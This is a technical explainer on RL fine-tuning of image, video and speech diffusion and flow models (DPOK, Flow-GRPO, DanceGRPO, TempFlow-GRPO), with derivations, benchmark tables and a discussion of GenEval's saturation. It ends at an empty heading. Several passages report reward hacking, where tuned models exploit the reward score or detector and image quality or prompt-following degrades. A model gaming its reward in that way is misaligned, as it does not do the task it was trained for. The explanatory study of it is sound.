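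Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) report in *DLPO* that the DPOK code computes the penalty as the distance between the two networks' noise predictions, $\lVert\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_\text{pre}\rVert$. The true KL term is the squared distance multiplied by $(1-\alpha_t)^2/\big(2\sigma_t^2\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, with $\sigma_t^2 = 1-\alpha_t$, this factor is about 0.5 at the cleanest step and 0.01 at the noisiest. Leaving it out would penalise changes at the noisy steps more heavily, relative to the clean ones, than the formula does, and the penalty would not actually be 0.001 per nat.

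### The baseline and the clipping

DDPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each image's reward. DPOK can instead subtract a learned value function, $V(x_t,c) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r(x_0,c)\mid x_t]$, the average reward of the images that the current model generates from the noisy state $x_t$. As in Fan and Lee's earlier work, a separate network learns this function from the rewards of finished images. DPOK fits the network by least squares.

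For the prompt "A dog on the moon", adding the value function raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51, and the aesthetic score rose slightly, from 5.57 to 5.60. A less noisy gradient can make more progress with a limited number of images. With a larger set of training prompts, adding the value function also led to a higher reward in less time.

In the single-prompt experiments, the model generates ten images per round and then makes five updates. The limit of 20,000 images allows 2,000 rounds and 10,000 updates. DDPO uses far fewer rounds, each much larger. After the first update in each round, the images come from an outdated model, so DPOK multiplies each step's contribution by the same probability ratio $\rho_t$ as DDPO, clipped to within 0.0001 of 1. Fan and colleagues' formula has only PPO's clipped term, without the minimum, so the reward gradient is zero whenever the ratio is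 outside this range.

Since clipping restrains the model only within a round, only the KL penalty pulls against a gradual drift away from the pretrained model.

### Penalising only old samples

Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with supervised, reward-weighted training on a fixed set of images from the pretrained model, similar to the method of Lee and colleagues. To make the comparison fairer, they added a KL penalty to the supervised method as well.

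Since all the samples come from the pretrained model, the convenient divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\text{pre}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, with the two distributions in the opposite order. Reducing it means giving high probability to the pretrained model's own images, which is ordinary training on those images. Adding it with weight $\gamma$ therefore just adds $\gamma$ to every reward. Fan and colleagues call this version KL-D, because it depends only on data from the pretrained model. Its loss is

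$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\text{pre}}\left[\big(r(x_0,c)+\gamma\big)\sum_{t>1}\frac{\lVert x_0 - f_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the clean image and the forward process produces $x_t$ by adding noise to $x_0$. Two images with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5 have weights in the ratio 1 to 3 when $\gamma=0$, but 2.5 to 3.5 when $\gamma=2$. As $\gamma$ grows, the weights become nearly equal and the training approaches plain imitation of the old images. The weights must also stay positive. Fan and colleagues set any negative ones to zero, and found that training could fail without this step.

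The second version, KL-O, compares the outputs of the two networks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\text{pre}}\left[\sum_{t>1}\frac{r(x_0,c)\,\lVert x_0 - f_\theta\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert f_\text{pre}-f_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

The paper derives KL-O by applying the triangle inequality to squared distances, which do not satisfy it in general. For the points 0, 1 and 2, it would require $4 \le 1+1$. The penalty still makes sense because an ideal pretrained network predicts the average of the clean images compatible with $x_t$, so replacing $x_0$ by $f_\text{pre}$ in the $\gamma$ term changes the loss only by a constant. With unlimited data and a perfect pretrained model, KL-D and KL-O would therefore be equivalent.

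Fan and colleagues compared KL-D and KL-O on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", using four values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 5. KL-D improved the aesthetic score only slightly, even at the largest values, and tended to lower ImageReward. KL-O removed the oversaturated colours better, but at large $\gamma$ it reduced ImageReward substantially. One possible reason for the difference is the small dataset. Over 8,000 updates of 128 images each, the supervised model trains on each of its 20,000 images about 50 times and may start to reproduce their particular details. KL-O gives it a smoother target than the images themselves.

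Neither supervised penalty controls the tuned model as directly as DPOK's does, partly because both compare the networks only on noisy versions of old images. Once tuning has changed the model, its trajectories pass through other noisy states that the penalty did not cover, and the network may make poor predictions there. DPOK generates new trajectories in every round and measures the divergence along them, so its penalty covers the states that the current model reaches.

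The order of the divergence matters too. Suppose a tuned model makes a garish kind of image 10% of the time, the pretrained model makes it once in a billion, and everything else keeps its original proportions. The divergence of the tuned model from the pretrained one is about 1.75 nats. In the opposite order, which is the supervised one, it is only about 0.11 nats, because the pretrained model's usual images have become just 10% less likely. A penalty in the supervised order is therefore good at preventing the loss of old images but does little to prevent bad new ones.

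The reward has a similar limitation. Fan and colleagues note in their conference slides that the pretrained model's samples may not be good or varied enough to learn from. If the model almost never draws four wolves, a fixed dataset of its samples contains few successful examples to give more weight. An online method can build on its first partial successes.

### The 2023 image experiments

The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The reward was ImageReward, which Fan and colleagues checked by measuring how often it agreed with people about which of two images was better. It agreed on 86% of pairs for prompts about colour, 74% for counting and 65% for complex prompts written by users. It agreed with people more often than two alternative scores did in every category except location.

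The DPOK experiments used a separate model for each of four prompts, which tested colour (a green rabbit), composition (a cat and a dog), counting (four wolves in a park) and location (a dog on the moon). DPOK generated 20,000 images during each run, and the supervised method, with KL-O, trained on 20,000 images from the original model. DPOK reached a higher ImageReward than the supervised method on all four prompts. The supervised models had lower aesthetic scores than the DPOK models, and sometimes lower than the original model.

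Eight people then compared sets of four images that the two methods had made from the same random seeds, without being told which model had produced them. On average, they preferred DPOK's images for both prompt matching and image quality. This supports DPOK as a whole for these prompts but doesn't isolate the effect of the online penalty, because the two methods also differ in their loss, their source of images and the order of the two models in the divergence. The penalty probably did contribute, since a DPOK model trained without it on the rabbit prompt produced some oversaturated and misshapen images.

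Another run used the prompt "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand. The pretrained model tended to draw whiskey-related images, whereas the tuned model drew flowers, and the average ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. The whiskey images were not what most users want, and the penalty for leaving the pretrained model was weak enough for the reward to outweigh it.

Training one model on many prompts was harder. For these runs Fan and colleagues reduced the KL weight to 0.001, added the value function and generated 50,000 images. The results, averaged over 30 images per prompt, were:

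| Prompt set | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic before | Aesthetic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CoCo, 104 prompts | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| DrawBench, 183 prompts | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The reward rose without any loss in aesthetic score. But both were measured on the training prompts, so they don't show how well the improvement carries over to new ones. Training also used only about 480 images per MS-CoCo prompt and 270 per DrawBench prompt, compared with 20,000 for each single-prompt model. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training on many prompts takes longer and needs more tuning and engineering.

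In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) also replace the final-sample KL with the trajectory KL. They describe DPOK's results on about 200 prompts as promising, but say DDPO trained stably on about 400 and performed better. They attribute DDPO's stability to its separate reward statistics for each prompt, but found that it also became unstable on larger prompt sets.

### A test on speech

Chen and colleagues tried these methods on WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that turns text into speech by denoising a raw audio waveform. The reward was UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. They used a second rating network, NISQA, to check for overfitting to the first, and a speech recogniser to measure how many words came out wrong.

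The DPOK paper compares its method with a variant called KLinR, which puts the KL term inside the reward. KLinR subtracts the trajectory's total log-ratio from the reward and uses the result as the reward in the usual policy gradient. This treats the penalty like any other reward, so the gradient estimate is much noisier. In the one-dimensional sampler with every shift at 0.02, the penalty's true gradient with respect to one shift is 1. DPOK gets exactly 1 from every trajectory, while KLinR's estimate averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 8.

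Their own method, DLPO, replaces the KL term with the model's original training loss. It adds noise to the audio that the current model has generated and penalises the model for predicting that noise badly. This loss does not refer to the pretrained model, so it limits drift only indirectly. Another version, OnlyDL, uses the loss without any reward. The scores on 200 unseen texts were:

| Method | UTMOS (the reward) | NISQA | Word error rate |
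|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 4.20 | 4.37 | 0.99% |
| Original model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5% |
| Reward-weighted regression | 2.18 | 3.00 | 8.9% |
| DDPO | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1% |
| KLinR | 3.02 | 3.73 | 1.3% |
| DPOK | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1% |
| OnlyDL | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4% |
| DLPO | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2% |

DDPO lowered the score it was meant to raise, so its failure was not reward hacking. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to uncontrolled drift from the original model. But their formula for DDPO has no baseline, and UTMOS scores are always positive, so training would raise the probability of every sample, however bad it sounded. Black and colleagues' version, which normalises rewards by prompt, might have done better.

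Both KL methods avoided this collapse, but neither improved much on the original model in the independent NISQA score. DPOK's UTMOS gain was also almost the same as that of OnlyDL, which never used the reward. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, suggest that the KL penalty stabilises training but may restrict exploration. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty had a larger relative weight. The reward and the penalty were both weighted 1, so the penalty was nominally 1,000 times as heavy relative to the reward as in the single-prompt image runs.

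KLinR's UTMOS reached 3.5 during training and then declined, while DPOK's stayed near 3.5. The decline would fit a noisier penalty gradient, but Chen and colleagues give identical pseudo-code for the two methods, so it is unclear how much the implementations differed. In a listening test, 11 people preferred an earlier version of DLPO in 67% of comparisons and the original model in 14%. They did not hear DPOK or KLinR, so only the automatic scores support DLPO's lead over the KL methods.

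## How does Flow-GRPO extend this to flow-matching models?

DDPO and DPOK need a sampler that takes random steps with known probabilities. Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux normally follow an ODE, which has no random steps. Flow-GRPO replaces the ODE with an SDE that gives the same distribution of images, and trains the model with a clipped policy gradient and a KL penalty on each step. For the baseline, it uses the average reward of a group of images generated for the same prompt.

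### What goes wrong with a deterministic sampler

A policy gradient learns by trying different actions in similar situations and comparing the rewards. Under the ODE, a given noisy image always leads to the same next image, so the starting noise is the only source of variety. In the flow model whose data are −1 and +1, equally common, every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. If the reward favours +1, trajectories that start below zero get low rewards, but the sampler never tries a different step from the same point, so the rewards don't show which step would have been better.

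Liu and colleagues point to a second problem with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a step's new probability to its old one. A deterministic step puts all its probability on a single point, so after almost any change to the weights, the new model moves to a different point and gives the old sample zero probability. The finished image does have a well-defined density under the ODE, but evaluating it takes a lot of computation. Nahim and colleagues describe much of the research on online reinforcement learning for flow models as a search for updates that avoid this difficulty.

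### Turning the ODE into an SDE

The sampler runs from $t=1$, pure noise, down to $t=0$. Write $s=1-t$ for the time since it started and $p$ for the density of its noisy images. Under the ODE, each image moves with velocity $-v$, and the density changes at the rate

$$\partial_s p = \nabla\cdot(v\,p).$$

Now give the sampler a different drift $b$ and let it add noise of strength $\sigma_t$. Noise spreads the density out, which contributes a second term:

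$$\partial_s p = -\nabla\cdot(b\,p) + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla\log p).$$

The two rates are equal if $b = -v + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p$. The extra drift pushes images towards higher density and exactly cancels the spreading caused by the noise. This holds for any $\sigma_t$, so the developer can choose how random the sampler is without changing the distribution of images at any noise level.

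The new drift contains the score, which a flow-matching network does not output directly. But the score follows from the velocity. Since $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ and the velocity is an estimate of $x_1-x_0$, the network also implies an estimate of the noise in the image:

$$\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t), \qquad \nabla\log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\hat x_1}{t}.$$

Substituting this and taking a step of size $\Delta$ gives the update rule that Liu and colleagues use:

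$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\,v_\theta - \frac{\sigma_t^2\,\Delta}{2t}\,\hat x_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary ODE step. The third removes a little more of the estimated noise, and the fourth adds fresh noise in its place. Each step is therefore a Gaussian of the form that DDPO and DPOK require, with a known variance, $\sigma_t^2\Delta$, and a mean $\mu_\theta$ that takes one call to the network to compute.

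In the example with data at −1 and +1, suppose the sampler is at $x_t=0.3$ when $t=0.5$. With $\Delta=0.1$, the ODE always moves it to 0.347. With $\sigma_t=0.7$, the SDE draws the next state from a Gaussian centred on 0.344 with a standard deviation of 0.22. About 6% of the draws land below zero, where −1 becomes the more likely outcome. With the SDE, the sampler can reach both data points from the same state, so training can compare their rewards.

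Flow-GRPO uses the noise schedule

$$\sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}, \qquad a = 0.7,$$

which Liu and colleagues chose because less noise slowed learning and too much ruined the images. The schedule gives 2.1 at $t=0.9$, 0.7 at $t=0.5$ and 0.23 at $t=0.1$, so most of the exploration happens early, while the layout of the image is still open. At $t=1$ the formula is infinite, and an implementation has to cap it there.

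### Comparing images within a group

GRPO stands for *group relative policy optimisation*, a method first used to train language models. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of $G$ images, and the advantage of image $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four images have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the steps that led to the fourth image more likely and those that led to the other three less likely, with the largest reduction for the first.

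DDPO's normalisation by prompt often used averages from earlier versions of the model. Flow-GRPO generates 24 images per prompt at once, so it compares images from the same version of the model. It doesn't need a value network either, which saves memory.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a large weight. If one image out of 24 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful image has an advantage of about 4.8 and each failure about −0.2. If all 24 earn the same reward, their differences from the mean are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

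### The objective

Flow-GRPO combines PPO's clipped objective with a KL penalty for each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\delta,1+\delta)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_\text{pre}\big)\Big)\right].$$

The sum over $t$ covers the $T$ denoising steps, and $p_\theta$ and $p_\text{pre}$ are the Gaussians from which the tuned and pretrained models would draw the next state. Every step of a trajectory uses the advantage computed for its finished image, as in DDPO, and training differentiates the penalty directly, as in DPOK.

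The KL weight $\beta$ is 0.04 for the GenEval and text-rendering tasks and 0.01 for PickScore. The advantage is measured in standard deviations of the group's rewards, so converting $\beta$ to units of raw reward requires multiplying it by that standard deviation. In the group of four images above, whose standard deviation is 0.3, a weight of 0.04 amounts to $0.04\times0.3=0.012$ units of raw reward per nat.

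### What the KL penalty charges for

The penalty follows the same equal-variance formula as in DPOK, and the distance between the two means depends only on the difference in velocity:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_\text{pre}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2\lVert v_\theta - v_\text{pre}\rVert^2.$$

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, this simplifies to

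$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}\;\lVert v_\theta - v_\text{pre}\rVert^2.$$

The factor $(1-t)/t$ makes late changes far more expensive than early ones. For a velocity change of length 1, with $a=0.7$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the costs are:

| Time $t$ | Shift in the step's mean | Standard deviation of the noise | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early) | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.018 |
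| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 (late) | 0.12 | 0.074 | 1.42 |

The mean moves by the same distance at both steps, but the early step adds nine times as much noise as the late one, so the shift is much harder to detect in the early step's samples. The KL divergence grows with the square of the ratio of shift to noise, so it is 81 times as large at the late step.

The contrast is greater still for changes to the predicted clean image, $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$. Late in the trajectory, $t$ is small, so the velocity has to change a lot to alter this prediction. The KL penalty for the same change in the prediction is about 6,600 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$.

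The penalty therefore leaves the model fairly free to rearrange a picture in the early steps but strongly discourages changes to textures and fine details in the late ones. That probably suits a reward for counting and positioning objects, which depends mostly on layout. A reward for legible lettering may depend more on the late steps, where the penalty restricts the model most.

The KL penalty also depends on the noise level $a$. For the same velocity change, the penalty would be about 32 times as large with $a=0.1$ as with $a=0.7$, although the ODE sampler, which does not use $a$, would produce the same images in both cases.

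### Ten steps for training, forty for use

Generating images takes much of the training time. Liu and colleagues found that training images don't need to be good, because the update only compares them with each other. They train with 10 stochastic steps per image but evaluate the tuned model with the usual 40 steps of the deterministic sampler. In tests without the KL penalty, training with 10 steps instead of 40 was more than four times as fast on all three tasks and reached the same final reward. Using five steps did not consistently help and sometimes slowed training.

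The 10-step images have visible faults, including colour drift and blurred details, whereas 40-step images from the ODE and the SDE look the same. The two samplers are equivalent only in the limit of small steps. To see the size of the error, suppose the training data contain a single picture, so the network can identify the noise exactly. From $t=0.9$, an SDE step of 0.1 should leave noise of amplitude 0.80 but leaves 0.87. A step of 0.025 should leave 0.875 but leaves 0.879.

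The tuned model may also behave differently under the ODE used to generate images than under the SDE used in training. The proof that the two agree relies on the formula that converts velocity into score, which holds for a well-trained flow-matching model but may no longer hold after reward tuning changes the velocity. The KL penalty is a sum over 10 stochastic steps, so it does not strictly bound how far the images from the 40-step ODE have moved. The evidence that the improvement carries over to the deterministic sampler is experimental.

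### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues tuned a separate model for each of three rewards, using LoRA and images of 512 by 512 pixels. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. The average text-rendering score rose from 0.59 to 0.92, and PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. The GenEval results by category, with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison, were:

| Category | Original model | After Flow-GRPO | GPT-4o |
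|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The largest gain was in position, which had the largest share of the training prompts (7 in 17). Liu and colleagues generated these prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including versions with the two objects in the opposite order. The training prompts still used the same sentence templates as the test, and the same object detector was used to compute the training reward and the test scores.

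The model's improvement extended beyond the combinations it was trained on. When Liu and colleagues trained it on 60 classes of object and tested it on 20 others, its score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects also improved at drawing five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48, though it still failed more than half the time. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for textures fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

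General image quality changed little when training included the KL penalty. For the model tuned on GenEval, the aesthetic score on the varied DrawBench prompts fell from 5.39 to 5.25, and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03. Without the penalty, quality fell much further.

Liu and colleagues also tried three simpler updates with the same number of images per group. One fine-tuned the model on the best image in each group, one weighted the images by reward, and one used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the best image relative to the worst. Flow-GRPO beat all three on both tasks compared, even when the other methods regularly generated new images. DPO with new images came second. Reward-weighted training did not improve over time, and Black and colleagues had found much the same in their work on DDPO.

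### How much does a GenEval score mean in 2026?

GenEval grades images with an object detector and a colour classifier. *GenEval* (2023) reported that these grades agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators. The benchmark still uses the same detector, although image models have changed a lot since then.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models. The original GenEval's scores were within about three percentage points of the human scores for the two oldest models, but were much too low for newer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4%, whereas people judged 93.1% of its images correct. GenEval's object detector was trained on ordinary photographs and can miss an object drawn from an unusual angle. GenEval's rules for position also reject some correct pictures,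 such as a suitcase under a table, because the two objects overlap too much.

With more detailed versions of the prompts, the four strongest models in the study all scored about 95% or more with human judges. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that current models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. In their replacement, GenEval 2, each prompt combines up to ten objects, attributes and relations. The best model they tested satisfied the whole prompt only 35.8% of the time.

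*EPIC* (2026), which presents another method for complex prompts, also treats GenEval as secondary evidence. Of the 227 images from its method that GenEval marked as wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. This is weaker evidence than the human study, since AI judges can be too lenient and EPIC scored below two rival methods on GenEval.

Flow-GRPO's lead of 11 points over GPT-4o is therefore hard to interpret. The detector can underrate a strong model by more than that, and Flow-GRPO trained its model to score well on that same detector. A score of 0.95 is also no longer exceptional. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, cites a score of 0.96 that another model, SANA 1.5, reached without reward tuning, by having a vision-language model choose the best of 2,048 images for each prompt.

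### Testing the tuned model with human judges

Bhatnagar's own experiment is a better test of what Flow-GRPO achieved. Bhatnagar gave the publicly released model tuned on GenEval 398 new prompts, of which 258 asked for harder combinations of familiar objects and 140 used everyday objects that the reward's detector cannot recognise. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges, neither of them the reward's detector, both accepted it. The original model got 41.2% of images correct, and the tuned model got 68.0%. On the prompts with new objects, the figure rose from 67.1% to 92.8%, so the training did more than exploit the detector's quirks about particular objects. A similar adapter for FLUX.1-dev raised its accuracy on the full set from 46.0% to 70.3%.

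Human judges accepted 76% to 79% of the tuned model's images, depending on the round of checks. Bhatnagar then asked whether a user could do as well by generating several images with the original model and keeping the best. For prompts that did not specify a position, a person found a correct image among three from the original model about as often as a single image from the tuned model was correct. For prompts that specified a position, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model 52% of the time, while 92% of single images from the tuned model were correct.

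These checks also showed that detector-based grading is biased towards the tuned model. In one check, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the original model. People found these picks 5.5 points less accurate than single images from the tuned model, but a judge built like the GenEval reward measured a gap of 10.8 points. The judge accepted 90% of the tuned model's correct images but only 79% of the correct images picked from the original model. Scores from this kind of judge therefore exaggerate the benefit of training, although the benefit on position prompts is far too large for this bias to explain.

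The tuned model also succeeded on 20 prompts for which the original model produced no correct image in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved ten of them but still failed on the others, including "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". None of these combinations was in the training set, so the tuned model must have applied what it learned about position from easier prompts, as DDPO's model did with its animals.

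For a reward of 0 or 1, an exact tilt multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, for every prompt. Bhatnagar also found that the odds rose about sixfold on average, but the factor varied widely between prompts, and random sampling could not explain 69% of the variation. The tuned model therefore doesn't behave like a tilt with a single $\beta$, at least as these judges measure correctness.

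Bhatnagar cites an estimate from the owner of the Flow-GRPO code that this training takes about 2,000 GPU hours, which would be about three and a half days on the 24 GPUs that Liu and colleagues used. For fewer than about 267,000 prompts, generating 16 images per prompt and selecting one would take less total GPU time than training and using the tuned model. A newer method reportedly reaches the same GenEval score in a total of about 90 GPU hours, though on faster GPUs.

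### DanceGRPO and video

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) independently presented nearly the same idea. It also converts the ODE into an SDE and compares images within a group. Xue, Wu and colleagues developed the method partly because DDPO and DPOK had become unstable beyond small sets of prompts. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX.1-dev and two video generators, HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-I2V, always training on more than 10,000 prompts.

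DanceGRPO starts every sample in a group from the same noise. Xue and colleagues saw unstable training and reward hacking in video generation when the starting noise differed. Sharing the noise means that differences in reward within a group come only from the random steps, which the update can credit. To save computation, DanceGRPO trains on a randomly chosen 60% of the steps in each trajectory. It has no KL penalty by default, because the penalty made little difference to performance in their tests.

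On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised HPS-v2.1, a learned score for human preference, from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297. The results on FLUX.1-dev show why the choice of reward matters:

| FLUX.1-dev | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Tuned on HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Tuned on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

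Tuning on the preference score alone made the images follow their prompts less closely and gave them an unnatural, oily look. Adding the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, undid this damage but also removed nearly half of the gain in preference score. Xue and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before summing the rewards, so that one with a wider numerical range does not dominate.

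For HunyuanVideo, an automatic score for motion quality rose from 1.37 to 3.85, and one for visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03. The paper describes the motion-quality gain as a 181% improvement, but that percentage depends on where zero is on the scale. In a separate human evaluation, artists preferred the tuned versions of FLUX.1-dev, HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-I2V.

### Where the method has spread

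In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production image and video models mostly relied on DPO or on methods that differentiate through the reward model, because earlier policy-gradient methods had been unstable at scale. Research on Flow-GRPO then grew quickly, and the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes work built on it in video, speech enhancement, 3D generation and robot control. This research does not show how many commercial image generators use the method.

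Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply Flow-GRPO's random step to a language model in *LaDi-RL*. The model generates a block of continuous numbers that represents its reasoning, in about ten denoising steps, and then writes an answer based on that block. The reward comes only after the answer, and a good block can still lead to a bad answer, so the model writes several answers from each block and the blocks are compared by their average reward. With one attempt per problem, its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher than that of ordinary token-by-token reinforcement learning in programming and 5.7 points higher in mathematics. The system also differs from its rivals in several other ways, including a force that pushes the blocks in a group apart, so the gains can't be attributed to Flow-GRPO's step alone.

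## Where along the trajectory should noise and credit go?

DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO credit every step with the finished image's reward, whether the step improved or damaged the image. DPOK's optional value function changes only the baseline subtracted from that reward.

To see why this works on average, write $V(x_t)$ for the average reward of the images that the current model makes from the noisy state $x_t$, and $\bar r$ for the average over all starting noise. Since $V(x_0)=r(x_0)$, the final reward splits into a contribution from the starting noise and one from each step:

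$$r(x_0)-\bar r = \big[V(x_T)-\bar r\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t)\big].$$

Each step's term is the change in expected reward that the step caused, which is the credit it should receive. The policy gradient multiplies the whole sum by that step's $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$. The other terms in this product average to zero, because earlier changes do not depend on the step's noise and later changes have a mean of zero whatever that noise is. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but the other terms make it noisier.

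Random noise at the other steps can make the credit assigned to one step much noisier. In the one-dimensional sampler with 50 equal steps, where the reward is the final position, suppose we compare two trajectories at any one step. About 45% of the time, the trajectory with the lower reward drew the better noise at that step.

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) reports similar rates for FLUX.1-dev, also with 50 steps. Luo and colleagues scored steps and finished images for 400 prompts with a preference model that can judge noisy images. The image with the worse final reward accounted for 37% of the steps rated better, and the image with the better final reward accounted for 44% of the steps rated worse. An unbiased estimate spread over 50 steps should produce rates of about this size, although Luo and colleagues treat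 them as a critical flaw in GRPO. Training on the preference model's step-by-step scores did not help either. It reached 0.348 on HPSv2, a learned preference score, compared with 0.365 for DanceGRPO.

### Early steps set the layout

At $t=0.9$, a noisy image in a flow-matching model is one part picture to nine parts noise. Averaging over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels shrinks the noise a hundredfold, so the patch's average brightness exceeds the remaining noise by about 11 to 1, but noise still hides details one pixel wide. The sampler can therefore settle large regions long before textures, and the layout is hard to change by the time fine detail becomes visible.

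He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, measured how much each step matters to the reward. They added random noise at a single step of an otherwise deterministic sampler, made 24 images for each of 200 prompts, and recorded the standard deviation of PickScore. It was highest when the noise came in the first three steps and close to zero when it came near the end. Part of this decline reflects the noise schedule, which adds much less noise late in the trajectory.

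Some rewards depend little on the early steps. In the molecule generator that Anil and colleagues studied, the first half of the trajectory accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reward. A molecule's stability may depend on exact atomic positions, which the sampler determines late.

Flow-GRPO's update emphasises the late steps. He and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to the velocity contains the factor

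$$\left(\frac1a+\frac a2\right)\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,(1-t)}{t}},$$

where $a$ is the noise level and $\Delta$ the step size. With equal steps, this factor is nine times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. Noise drawn at a late step hardly affects PickScore, so its average contribution to the update is small, but the factor amplifies its random fluctuations. He and colleagues multiply each step's loss by the amount of noise the step adds, $\sigma_t\sqrt\Delta$. This cancels the dependence on $t$ and leaves a factor proportional to $\Delta$.

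### Adding noise at one step at a time

TempFlow-GRPO also changes how the images are made:

1. The deterministic sampler runs from the starting noise to a chosen step.
2. At that step, the program draws several random versions of the next state.
3. The deterministic sampler finishes each branch, and the reward function scores the results.
4. The program repeats this for the other steps, and each step's advantage comes from its own branches.

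Branches from the same state differ only in the noise drawn at that step, so any difference in their rewards is due to that noise. He et al. used four starting noises with six branches each, for a total of 24 samples, the same as Flow-GRPO's group size. They compared branches that share a starting noise.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) interprets branching as a Monte Carlo estimate of how the reward depends on the next state, similar to the "vine" sampling in TRPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. Branching therefore estimates this dependence directly, which would otherwise require a learned value function.

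The extra information takes more computation. For each starting noise, branching six ways at each of ten steps takes about 280 network calls, compared with 60 for six ordinary trajectories, and ten times as many reward evaluations. Comparing the methods by training steps alone would therefore overstate the benefit of branching. He and colleagues also plot PickScore against GPU hours, where TempFlow-GRPO still stays ahead of Flow-GRPO and ends with a higher score. This is evidence that branching and reweighting together improve both speed and final reward, but it doesn't separate their effects.

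*MixGRPO* (2025) uses the stochastic sampler inside a window of consecutive steps and the deterministic one elsewhere. The window moves from noisier to cleaner steps as training proceeds, and only the steps inside it are used to update the model. In theory, the mixed sampler still has the pretrained model's distribution at every noise level, apart from errors due to finite steps and an imperfect score. The method mainly saves computation, since a window of four steps in a 16-step trajectory, for example, needs only a quarter of the gradient calculations.

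### Grouping steps into chunks

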